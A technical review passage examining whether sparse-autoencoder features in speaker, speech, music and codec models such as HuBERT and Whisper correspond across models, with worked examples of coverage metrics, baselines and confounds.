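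Different features can also receive the same description. Automatic labelling in *AudioSAE* described a latent that fires on the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mostly from music and environmental sounds. A latent for "da" could well have received the same label. In *SharedSAE*, scores for how well a description fits a latent's activity correlated at about 0.92 between language models, but scores for how well it fits the latent's causal effect correlated at only 0.37. A shared description is strong evidence only if it is specific enough to predict which new recordings will activate each latent.

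### Single features and whole spaces

All five claims concern pairs of latents. Whether two embedding spaces are similar as a whole is a different question. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish representational universality, which concerns the information in representations, from implementation universality, which concerns whether individual components do the same job.

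If two SAEs are trained on the same two-dimensional embeddings, one might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.71 with a direction in the other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports a related result for real networks. Individual latents differed between SAEs, but the coordinates they jointly gave to a continuous quantity, such as hue, were highly consistent. Pitch and brightness may behave the same way in speaker models.

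Individual latents can also match across two models when their feature spaces as a whole do not. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents from different language models by their activations. They report that a set of pairs with a mean correlation of 0.6 may score only 0.03 on SVCCA, a measure of how well two sets of directions line up as a whole. The paired latents activate on similar words, but their directions are arranged differently in the two models.

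Scores that compare whole representation spaces also need a baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several common scores are above zero even for unrelated embeddings, by an amount that grows roughly as d/n for d dimensions and n inputs. A comparison of two speaker models on 1,000 clips would therefore have a baseline about ten times as high as a comparison on 10,000 clips. Scores based on nearest neighbours are less affected. If each clip has ten neighbours among 1,000 clips, unrelated models share about 1% of those neighbours.

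### One Spanish latent against two

To summarise a comparison of two dictionaries, Aparin and colleagues count the latents that have a good enough counterpart. The coverage of dictionary A by dictionary B at a threshold θ is

C(A by B) = number of latents a in A for which the largest IoU(a, b), over all b in B, exceeds θ

Dividing the count by the number of latents in A gives a share. Aparin and colleagues set θ to 0.5. Coverage depends on the direction of the comparison, as the TitaNet data show.

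The language test set of Pluth and colleagues contains 400 English and 400 Spanish clips. Annotators heard 279 of the Spanish speakers as female and 121 as male. Let model A's dictionary have one latent for Spanish, and model B's one for Spanish-speaking women and one for Spanish-speaking men. If all three latents are perfect detectors, the overlaps are

IoU(Spanish, Spanish female) = 279/400 ≈ 0.70

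IoU(Spanish, Spanish male) = 121/400 ≈ 0.30

At a threshold of 0.5, B covers all of A, but A covers only half of B. The models themselves need not differ at all, since the Spanish latent splits in just this way when the dictionary for TitaNet alone grows. Other thresholds give other results:

| Threshold | Latents of A covered by B | Latents of B covered by A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
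| 0.5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.7 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The match at 0.5 also depends on the test set having more women than men. With 200 of each, both overlaps would be exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so coverage would be zero in both directions. When a latent splits into parts that never fire together, at most one part can have an IoU above 0.5 with the original.

Detection errors matter much less here. If two models each had a single Spanish latent with the recall and precision that Pluth and colleagues measured, and their errors were independent, the two latents would still have an IoU of about 0.90.

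The number of matches depends on the similarity measure as well as the threshold. Over all 800 clips, the Pearson correlations of A's latent with B's two latents are 0.73 and 0.42, so a threshold of 0.5 again gives one match. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use the cosine of the activations, which is the same calculation without subtracting the means. For a split like this one, each part's cosine is the square root of its share, which gives 0.84 and 0.55. Both pairs now pass the 0.5 threshold, so coverage is complete in both directions.

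Suvorikova and colleagues let a latent distribute its activity over several counterparts instead of requiring a single match. In this example, 70% of the Spanish latent's activity would go to the female latent and 30% to the male one. The shares are less clean in a full dictionary, where all latents compete for the same counterparts.

A simpler remedy is to combine B's two latents into one that fires whenever either does. The combined latent has an IoU of 1 with A's latent. But a dictionary of 300 latents contains 44,850 pairs, and a search through that many will find some good matches by chance.

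### What a match has to beat

The same problem affects ordinary comparisons, because researchers usually keep only the best match for each latent. Gröger and colleagues show that taking the maximum of many similarities inflates the result even when the models are unrelated, and that the inflation grows with the number of candidates. The correlation of two unrelated latents over n recordings typically varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The dictionaries in *AudioSAE* have 6,144 latents, and the best of that many unrelated candidates would reach a correlation of about 0.13 on 800 clips and about 0.5 on 50 clips.

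Rare latents are more likely to match perfectly by chance. If every latent fired on just one clip, each picked at random from 800, each latent in A would have about eight counterparts in B with an IoU of 1. A comparison should therefore leave out latents that fire only a few times.

Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its embedding of one clip is paired with the other model's embedding of a different clip, and then repeating the whole search, including the choice of the best match. A real match should score higher than nearly all the matches found after shuffling.

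Gurnee and colleagues set a different baseline when they compared neurons, the individual units of a network's layers, across GPT-2 language models that differed only in their seed. They replaced the second model's neurons with random mixtures of them and subtracted the best correlation with a mixture from the best correlation with a real neuron:

excess correlation of neuron i = maxⱼ r(i, neuron j) − maxⱼ r(i, mixture j), averaged over the other models

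The mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons, so a high excess means the individual neurons match beyond any similarity between the layers. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, but said no threshold is principled. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), kept the threshold and also set the universal neurons to zero to test whether they affect the model's output.

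Choosing the best match separately for each latent also allows several latents to be matched to the same counterpart, so it gives an upper limit on one-to-one matching. The difference may be small. For SAEs with different seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the two procedures selected almost the same latents, with an IoU of 0.978. However, one-to-one matching gives a latent a partner even if no good one exists. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that pairings based on encoder directions and on decoder directions can largely agree even though few of the pairs are closely aligned.

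Duplicates within a dictionary distort coverage too. If A has five near-copies of a laughter latent and B has one, all five count as covered, so one shared feature is counted five times. On music, 1,368 of the 6,144 latents that Aparin and colleagues trained on Whisper's first layer had a duplicate in the same dictionary, compared with 33 for HuBERT's first layer. Merging duplicates before counting would remove this difference between the models.

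Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings with different seeds do not learn identical dictionaries, so coverage between two models should be judged against the coverage between two such SAEs rather than against 100%. If two SAEs trained on TitaNet embeddings covered 60% of each other and TitaNet covered 30% of ECAPA-TDNN, the cross-model coverage would be half of the same-model coverage. Retraining the speaker model itself with a new seed would add a useful intermediate comparison. Gurnee and colleagues compared models that differed only in seed because they expected larger differences between models to leave less in common.

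An untrained network provides a baseline. Its weights are random, but its output still depends on the input sound, so an SAE could find latents for silence or loud music in it. If two untrained speaker models share such latents, finding them in two trained models is weak evidence of what either model learned in training. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of how speech models represent the sounds of language, concluded that reporting results for randomly initialised models is crucial.

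Steering tests and feature descriptions also need random baselines. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, a test of targeted changes to the model's output. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Two latents could therefore have sensible labels and the expected steering effects even if their SAEs learned little about either model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for untrained networks.

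### Confounds in speaker models

Even a match that passes these controls may arise only because the two models were trained on the same recordings. Many speaker models learn from VoxCeleb. If a celebrity in its videos always appears in the same studio, the studio's echo helps to identify that person, and two models trained on those videos may both learn a feature for the echo. The match would be real, but the feature might be missing from a model trained on other speech. Comparing models with no training recordings in common would test whether the match depends on shared data.

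The SAE's own training data matter in the same way. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings from different datasets. When each direction could have only one partner, 25% to 57% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, so much of each dictionary had no counterpart in the other. A comparison of speaker models should train both SAEs on embeddings of the same recordings, so that differences in the data are not mistaken for differences between the models.

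Correlated attributes are harder to handle. Pluth and colleagues checked the English clips that wrongly activated their Spanish latent and judged that 91% came from native Spanish speakers. (The figure presumably comes from a larger collection, since the latent's precision implies only about three such errors in the test set.) The latent may therefore respond partly to accent. For example, model A might have a latent for the Spanish language and model B one for native Spanish speakers, whatever language they speak. If all the Spanish clips come from native speakers and none of the English ones do, the two latents fire on the same 400 clips and their IoU is 1. Adding 400 clips of native Spanish speakers talking in English lowers it to 0.5. Distinguishing the two features requires clips that break the usual link between language and accent.

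Sex raises the same issue because it is correlated with pitch and other properties of the voice. It can also be hard to label. Pluth and colleagues left gender out of their search for features because annotators found even perceived gender less clear-cut than expected.

The choice of clips can change the result even when both dictionaries stay the same. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds on a very small language model and found about 2.6% more mismatch on stories about families than on stories about animals. This small effect was not consistent in larger models. In speaker models, a poor choice of clips could have a much larger effect. If the Spanish test set contained only women, A's Spanish latent and B's female-Spanish latent would have an IoU of 1. B's male-Spanish latent would never fire, so a researcher who left out silent latents would report complete coverage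 in both directions.

Testing whether another model shares TitaNet's hold-music latent requires recordings of hold music, so a collection of celebrity interviews would give no information about it. Pluth and colleagues found the latent using call recordings that are not public, so other researchers cannot run a second speaker model on the same clips.

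## Do features found in one audio model appear in another?

The TitaNet study used private call recordings. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues used large public collections of speech, music and everyday sounds to match the latents of two public models, HuBERT and Whisper, one by one. On recorded speech, fewer than 3% of HuBERT's latents had a counterpart in Whisper. Yet both models have latents for laughter, sighs and sneezing, and for phonemes (individual speech sounds, such as "s" and "m").

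### Few matches between HuBERT and Whisper

Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on every encoder layer of HuBERT base and Whisper small. Each SAE has 6,144 latents, eight for each of the layer's 768 dimensions. The SAEs use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, with k = 50. This keeps an average of 50 latents active per frame across a clip, so a complicated frame can have more than 50 and a simple one fewer. The SAEs for both models learned from the same mixture of about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Differences in the SAEs' size or training data therefore cannot explain a lack of matches.

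Aparin and colleagues compared HuBERT and Whisper latents on 500 clips each from LibriSpeech (audiobooks), FSD50K (sound events) and MTG-Jamendo (music). They recorded which latents fired on each 20-millisecond frame and counted a HuBERT latent as covered if its IoU with some Whisper latent was above 0.5. As a reference, they trained a second SAE with a new seed on the same HuBERT embeddings. This reference measures how much two SAEs differ on the same model, but not how much retraining HuBERT would change the latents.

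The table gives the number of HuBERT latents, out of 6,144, that have a match.

| Test clips | HuBERT compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Whisper | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |
| Speech | second HuBERT SAE | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
| Sound events | Whisper | 25 | 25 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Sound events | second HuBERT SAE | 447 | 1,395 | 2,292 | 2,725 | 1,826 |
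| Music | Whisper | 44 | 29 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Music | second HuBERT SAE | 363 | 1,517 | 2,537 | 3,390 | 2,267 |

On speech, between 0.8% and 2.9% of HuBERT's latents match one of Whisper's. At layer 12, the share is 0.2% on sound events and 0.1% on music. The sound-event and music figures each come from less than half an hour of audio, compared with about 4.2 hours for speech.

Few of these matches are likely to be coincidences. An average latent fires on 50/6,144 of the frames, or 0.8%. If two unrelated latents each fire on a share p of the frames, their expected IoU is p/(2 − p), which is about 0.004 for p = 0.8%. Their expected IoU would reach 0.5 only if each fired on two-thirds of the frames. A dictionary may contain a few latents that fire this often, and Aparin and colleagues do not say what the matched latents respond to, so some of the 50 matched latents at layer 1 could be among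 them.

*AudioSAE* states in its abstract that "over 50%" of features remain consistent across random seeds. Only three of the 15 seed comparisons in the table exceed 50% (layers 10 and 12 on speech, and layer 10 on music). At layer 1, the share is 6% to 7% on all three sets of clips.

Low agreement between seeds also changes how the Whisper counts compare across layers. At layer 1, the 50 matches on speech are 12% of the number a second HuBERT SAE achieves, compared with 2% at layer 7 and 6% at layer 12. By this measure, Whisper and HuBERT agree most at layer 1, even though the raw count is lowest there. This may be because the first layers stay close to the sound itself, before the training objective has much influence.

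Aparin and colleagues report no second seed for Whisper, so we don't know how well a Whisper SAE would match a retrained copy. They do compare each finished SAE with its state halfway through training. At layer 7, on speech, 3,637 HuBERT latents match a latent from the halfway point, but only 1,610 Whisper latents do. The Whisper SAE evidently changed more in the second half of training, so two Whisper SAEs trained from different seeds might agree less than the two HuBERT SAEs do.

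### Could the method have missed matches?

For two latents that fire equally often, an IoU above 0.5 means they share more than two-thirds of their frames. This is a strict requirement when a frame lasts 20 milliseconds. Suppose a HuBERT latent fires for five frames on every "m", and a Whisper latent does the same but starts two frames later. They share three frames out of seven, so their IoU is 0.43 and they don't count as a match. Such lags are plausible because both encoders use the sound before and after each frame, so a latent can fire at the beginning of a sound or at its end. HuBERT's layer 11 has separate latents for the beginning and the end of speech.

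Thousands of latents in the two HuBERT SAEs passed the same threshold, so its strictness alone does not explain the result. But a time lag between Whisper and HuBERT would lower only the Whisper counts, because both HuBERT SAEs take the same vectors as input. Allowing a lag of a few frames, or comparing whole clips, would show how many matches the frame-by-frame test missed.

Feature splitting could also hide matches. Suvorikova and colleagues note that features split across both dictionary sizes and seeds. The dictionaries here are the same size, and differences between seeds already lower the HuBERT reference counts, which leaves splitting that depends on the model. For example, HuBERT might have one latent for "s", while Whisper has separate latents for "s" at the start, middle and end of a word. Coverage could then miss the correspondence, as with the Spanish latents.

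Nearly half of the SAEs' training audio was music, so some latents probably never fired on the audiobook test clips and could not have matched anything. The comparison with the halfway point limits how much this matters. At layer 12, 4,340 of HuBERT's latents matched a halfway latent on the speech clips, so at least that many fired. The 180 with a Whisper counterpart are at most 4.1% of those that fired. The same calculation gives upper bounds of 1.8% to 3.8% for the other four layers. At least 4,650 of Whisper's latents fired at layer 12, so HuBERT's latents had plenty of candidates to match.

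Whisper's early dictionaries contain many duplicates. On speech, 793 of its layer-1 latents have a near-copy in the same dictionary, compared with 27 for HuBERT. Duplicates in Whisper's dictionary can lower coverage because they leave fewer distinct latents for HuBERT's to match, while duplicates in HuBERT's dictionary would raise it. By layer 12 the counts are almost equal, at 230 for Whisper and 219 for HuBERT, but coverage is still below 3%.

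The choice of layers is a more serious problem. The table appears to pair layers with the same number, but layer 7 of one model may not serve the same function as layer 7 of the other. Latents change quickly with depth even within HuBERT. On speech, only 92 of its layer-1 latents have a counterpart at layer 4, and 453 of its layer-7 latents have one at layer 10. The 50 matches between HuBERT and Whisper at layer 1 are not so few compared with that 92. A fairer test would compare each HuBERT layer with all 12 Whisper layers and keep the best result.

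Lags, model-specific splitting and mismatched layers could together hide many matches, unlike silent latents and duplicates. But the count for layer 10 on speech would have to rise from 125 to 4,295 to reach the level of the second HuBERT SAE, so a large part of the difference is probably real.

### Different data and different objectives

Aparin and colleagues think the mismatch is likely due to differences in training data and objectives. HuBERT learned to predict which acoustic group each hidden frame belonged to in English audiobooks, while Whisper learned to transcribe and translate speech from the web. The difference in data is larger than *AudioSAE* implies. The paper gives 60,000 hours for HuBERT but links to the base model's checkpoint, which was trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, as *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) also states. Whisper's 680,000 hours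 are therefore about 700 times HuBERT's, not 11 times.

The counts fit this explanation. Matches on speech rise from 50 to 180 with depth, while matches on music fall from 44 to 6. Both models need to represent speech in their later layers, but HuBERT was trained only on audiobooks, which put little pressure on how it organised music. Aparin and colleagues also found that Whisper's middle layers have a distinct group of music latents with unusually high activations, whereas HuBERT's latents for speech, music and other sounds have similar strengths.

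Still, comparing two models that differ in both data and objective cannot show which difference matters. Comparisons with WavLM, a speech model that follows HuBERT's design but also trains on simulated noise and overlapping voices, would better separate the two. *Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition* reports that WavLM Base learned from the same 960 hours of speech as HuBERT Base, and that WavLM Base+ has the same architecture as WavLM Base but learned from about 94,000 hours. Comparing HuBERT Base with WavLM Base would therefore mainly test the effect of the training task, and comparing the two WavLM models would test the effect of the data. Aparin and colleagues name WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, an older relative of HuBERT, among the models they lacked the computing power to study comprehensively.

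### Shared concepts without shared latents

Aparin and colleagues tested every latent as a detector of named sounds on 1,000 labelled clips, using a range of activation thresholds. They linked a latent to a label if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.5 at any threshold. HuBERT has laughter latents at layers 1 to 6, and Whisper has them at layers 1, 6 and 9. Latents for sighs and sneezing appeared in both models at various layers from 1 to 7. Aparin and colleagues report latents for whispered speech only in HuBERT, where the best had an F1 of 0.6. They found no reliable latents for breathing or animal sounds.

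Two latents can pass this test and still fire on mostly different clips. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 clips contain laughter, and one latent in each model fires on 60 of those clips and on 40 clips without laughter. Both latents then have an F1 of 0.6. If their hits and errors are independent, both fire on about 38 clips, and at least one fires on about 162. Their IoU is 0.23, far below the threshold for a match, although "laughter" is a fair label for both.

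The label search also uses whole clips, whereas the coverage count compares frames. If one latent fired on the bursts of a laugh and the other on the breaths in between, they could identify the same clips without ever firing on the same frame. Both models have a laughter latent in layers 1 and 6. The IoU of those pairs would be useful, but Aparin and colleagues do not report it.

Phonemes show a similar gap. Aparin and colleagues labeled a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames on which the latent fired. They counted a frame as correct if any of its active latents had the right label. At layer 12, accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

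This is a lenient test because a frame has about 50 active latents. If each of them had a label drawn at random from 40 phonemes, at least one label would be right with a probability of

1 − (39/40)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.72

Many active latents may have no phoneme label, which would lower the chance level, but Aparin and colleagues give no baseline. The scores suggest that both dictionaries cover most phonemes. They don't show how many latents each phoneme has, or whether those latents split the phoneme by speaker, neighbouring sounds or position in the word.

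In another experiment, Aparin and colleagues used recordings of people pronouncing the letters of the alphabet to train classifiers that recognise vowels from the latents. One or two latents were enough to recognise a single vowel, but they had to delete 1,152 latents, about 19% of the dictionary, to make the letter "A" unrecognisable. The number depends on the classifier, and a more constrained one failed after they removed only 160 to 400 latents. Either way, information about one vowel is spread over hundreds of latents, so two models can both represent the vowel fully and still divide it differently.

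The most likely explanation for both findings is that HuBERT and Whisper represent many of the same properties, but their SAEs distribute those properties over latents that fire on different frames. The agreement on labels is also weaker evidence than it seems that the two models learned the same things. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that latents from untrained language models often get interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones, and Aparin and colleagues did not test an untrained HuBERT or Whisper.

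Other SAEs trained on the same model families also contain phoneme latents. In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) trained one on HuBERT's final feed-forward layer and found that a small group of high-variance latents aligned with phonetic events. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (November 2024), Sadov described a dictionary of 200 latents for Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. It has a latent for "m" and another for "th", but "ch" and "sh" share one. Turning down the "th" latent removed "th" from several places in a transcript. Sadov also found interpretable latents in the largest Whisper model, but did not match them with those of the smallest. Matching latents between two Whisper models of different sizes would be a much easier test than matching them between Whisper and HuBERT.

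### WavLM, music models and audio-text models

*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) comes closest to comparing HuBERT and WavLM. It applies the same TopK sparse autoencoder setup, with 2,048 latents, to four models: HuBERT, WavLM, the music model MERT and the sound-tagging model AST. The data are ten hours of exercises by 20 professional singers, with each recording reduced to a single vector by averaging over its frames. In both HuBERT and WavLM, latents from an early layer predicted pitch best. Latents from layer 12 were better at predicting formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another.

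The two models therefore seem to process a voice in a similar order. However, the study did not match individual latents between the models, and its predictions combine many latents. It also used different early layers, layer 3 in HuBERT and layer 1 in WavLM, because singing technique was easiest to recognise there, with accuracies of 73.0% and 72.5%. If the best layers differ even between two such similar models, pairing layers by number is risky for HuBERT and Whisper.

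Speech models may also be similar in how their vectors relate to one another. *[b] = [d]* (2026) compares the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. According to the equation in its full title, the vector for the sound "d", minus the one for "t", plus the one for "p", roughly equals the vector for "b". "D" differs from "t" in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, and "b" differs from "p" in the same way. If the equation holds in one model, it also holds after any rotation of that model's vectors, so several models can share it without having any direction in common.

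Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, looked for relations of this kind between the latents of two music models, MuQ and MusicFM. They searched for rings of 12 latents in which each latent responds to the same type of chord as the one before it, but one semitone higher, and the twelfth leads back to the first.

For each model, Lin and Xia trained three SAEs on the same songs at three neighbouring pitches and made latents with the same index numbers activate at the same time in all three. If latent 40 of one SAE responds to C major, latent 40 of the next should then respond to C sharp major. They searched the first SAE for the latent whose direction was most similar to this C sharp latent, took it as the next step in the ring, and repeated the procedure from there. Labels are needed only at the end, when a few labelled examples are enough to name the whole ring.

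Both models have a ring for major chords and a ring for minor chords, but only MuQ has a ring that reflects the key of a piece. For example, in a piece in B flat major, one latent in this ring fires when the chord is built on E flat, the fourth note of the scale.

MusicFM does contain information about the key, as the next table shows. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with labels on a model's raw vectors. For the second row, Lin and Xia trained an ordinary SAE and picked the latents whose encoder directions were most similar to the probe's. The figures are accuracies on the song collection GTZAN, ignoring confusions between a major key and the minor key with the same notes.

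| Method | MuQ | MusicFM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| Selected SAE latents | 48.8% | 30.6% |

The probe identifies the key equally well from either model, but only MuQ has individual latents that identify it. Lin and Xia found a similar gap for the tonic and the dominant, the first and fifth notes of a key's scale. Linear probes detected weak signals for both, but the SAE had no latents for them. They suggest that the probe detects these notes by combining other features, such as the chords being played. It is unknown whether this also explains the difference between MuQ and MusicFM. All of these SAEs were trained on only 326 synthesised songs, so training on more varied music might still reveal a key ring in MusicFM.

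Lin and Xia did not pair MuQ's latents with MusicFM's. The chord rings could be used to do this, because pairing the two C major latents determines the other 11 pairs in advance. Checking whether the two latents in each of those pairs fire on the same chord would be a strict test of a match.

Models trained on audio and text may organise their latents in yet another way. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs on seven audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*. In CLAP-HTSAT, an audio-text model, the evidence for a label is concentrated in about eight latents on average. In speech encoders, it is spread over larger sets of latents, many of which respond to several unrelated things. It would be hard to match latents one to one between CLAP-HTSAT and a speech encoder, even if both sets identified the same sounds.

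Batra and colleagues also degraded the recordings. A Whisper model's embeddings kept roughly the same direction, but the latents that a classifier relied on stopped firing. Match counts from clean audiobooks may therefore not hold for noisy recordings.

### One recipe applied to several codecs

Three studies apply the same SAE method to several codecs or other autoencoders that compress and reconstruct audio. They test whether each model's latents carry the same properties, but none matches latents between models.

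In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) examined the codecs EnCodec and WavTokenizer and the autoencoder used by the music generators Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm. They trained linear classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the latents, with 66 classes for pitch and 20 for each of the others. Pitch was easy to predict in all three models, with accuracies between 0.75 and 0.87. Accuracy for loudness was 0.56 to 0.63 with EnCodec and 0.17 to 0.49 with the other two. Timbre was hard to predict in all three, with accuracies between 0.17 and 0.46.

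Similar accuracy on pitch is not evidence of matching latents, because each classifier learns its own weights for its own dictionary. Take music with four equally common notes, C, D, E and F. Model A has one latent for each note. Model B's four latents each respond to two notes:

| Note played | Latent "C or D" | Latent "E or F" | Latent "C or E" | Latent "D or F" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
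| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear classifier for model B can score each note by adding up the two latents that include it. When C is playing, C scores 2, D and E each score 1, and F scores 0, so the classifier always identifies the pitch correctly. The classifier for model A does too. But the highest IoU between any latent in A and any in B is 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold used in *AudioSAE*, so coverage is zero in both directions.

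The dictionaries in the study by Paek and colleagues also differ in how many latents are active at once. In WavTokenizer's, 99.3% to 99.9% of the latents are inactive at any one time, compared with 55% to 95% in EnCodec's. With 4,096 latents, 99.9% inactive would leave about 4 active in WavTokenizer's, and 55% inactive would leave about 1,840 active in EnCodec's.

In March 2026, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* compared how four codecs encode accent, using one vector per recording. It gave one classifier only the identities of the active latents, and another only their strengths, sorted from largest to smallest, without indicating which latents they belonged to. The table shows the F1 score for telling American from British accents, and how many points each classifier loses when it uses the SAE instead of the original vector. Each dictionary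 has ten latents per dimension, and the number of active latents is 5% of the number of dimensions.

| Codec | F1, original vector | All activations | Which latents fire | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

Information about accent lies mostly in how strongly the latents fire in DAC, but mainly in which latents fire in Mimi and SpeechTokenizer. The study links this difference to training, because Mimi and SpeechTokenizer were also trained to match the vectors of WavLM and HuBERT, which capture phonemes well. EnCodec does badly on every measure, perhaps partly because it has only 128 dimensions. Under the 5% rule, it has seven active latents, compared with 52 for DAC.

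The IoU ignores activation strength, so it could miss a feature that DAC represents by activating the same latents more strongly. Correlating activations would be a better way to match such features. However, DAC's sorted strengths could reflect recording conditions instead of accent if American and British speakers are unevenly distributed among the 11 datasets that the recordings come from.

The same study tested EnCodec at three compression rates. The original vectors were almost equally good for recognising accent, with F1 scores of 81.1, 80.2 and 80.2 at 1.5, 6 and 12 kilobits per second. With two latents per dimension, the SAE scored 7 points lower at the lowest rate and about 17 points lower at the other two. Even within one codec, then, an SAE can preserve the same information better at one compression rate than at another.

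A September 2026 follow-up with the same main title, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, added a fifth codec, Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer, and turned to steering. For each codec and each pair of groups, such as women and men, it selected the 30 latents most associated with either group. It then changed their activations, decoded the result to audio and used a separate classifier to label the voice.

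Steering from female to male worked in all five codecs. The reverse worked well in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen codec, but less well in DAC and EnCodec. Steering age gave less consistent results. Steering young speakers to sound old raised the predicted age from about 33 to 52 in SpeechTokenizer, but in EnCodec the predicted age stayed below its starting point at every steering strength. Steering also generally made the words harder to recognise, which suggests that the selected latents affect other properties of the speech too.

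The success with gender in all five codecs shows that each has some latents that influence how male or female a voice sounds. It does not show that these latents match across codecs, because the study selected them separately for each codec and changed them as a group. The dictionaries also differ in size, from 1,280 latents for EnCodec to 10,240 for DAC. Changing randomly chosen latents produced smaller shifts, but the study ran this control only on Mimi, so it is unclear how much the effect in the other four codecs depends on which latents are changed.

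## How much of the mismatch comes from the sparse autoencoder itself?

Comparing HuBERT's features with Whisper's also means comparing two sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If retraining HuBERT's SAE from a new seed would produce different latents, a latent can lack a match in Whisper's SAE even though both models represent the same feature. Most measurements of this seed dependence come from language models, where it is large.

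### Why two training runs disagree

An SAE starts from random directions, and training adjusts them in small steps that lower the loss. Different runs can end at different solutions because the loss isn't convex, meaning it isn't shaped like a single bowl. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. The latents reconstruct both inputs perfectly if their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), in either order. Halfway between these two solutions, both latents have the direction (0.5, 0.5), so the best reconstruction of either input is (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.5. If the loss were convex, it would be zero there too, because the point midway between two lowest points of a bowl can't be higher than they are.

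Reordering is harmless because researchers can undo it by matching latents, but dictionaries with different directions can also reconstruct the data almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues showed this by training SAEs with 3,200 latents on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, the type that Aparin and colleagues used on HuBERT and Whisper, recovered only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, yet its reconstructions captured about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, all four SAE types captured 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

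An SAE trained on real language-model vectors also has a lot of freedom in which decoder directions it learns. Korznikov and colleagues forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The SAE still captured 79% of the variance, compared with 85% without the restriction.

Dictionary size is another choice, and it sets how finely an SAE divides features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others could replace latents it already had. The researchers also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of another SAE, and found that latents in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. For example, a "Spanish, male" latent might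 break down into "Spanish" and "male".

A dictionary can also be too large for the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) scored the agreement between two dictionaries by pairing their directions one to one and averaging the cosines. With 160 latents for 80 true features, an SAE scored 0.95 against the true features, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. Several latents can match one feature well, and each run keeps a different selection. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores were 0.75 against the true features and 0.60 between runs.

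### Feature absorption

A latent can also fail to activate when its feature is present, a problem called absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent for words that start with S. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short". The general latent then doesn't activate on that word. In a toy dataset with four features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

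Suppose two SAEs each have a Spanish latent and the test set has 400 Spanish clips. In one SAE, a latent for a regional accent absorbs 100 clips, so the Spanish latent doesn't fire on them. In the other, a latent for a different accent absorbs a different 100. The two Spanish latents fire together on 200 clips, and every clip activates at least one of them, so their IoU is 200/400, or 0.5. They fail the test that Aparin and colleagues used, although neither fires on English.

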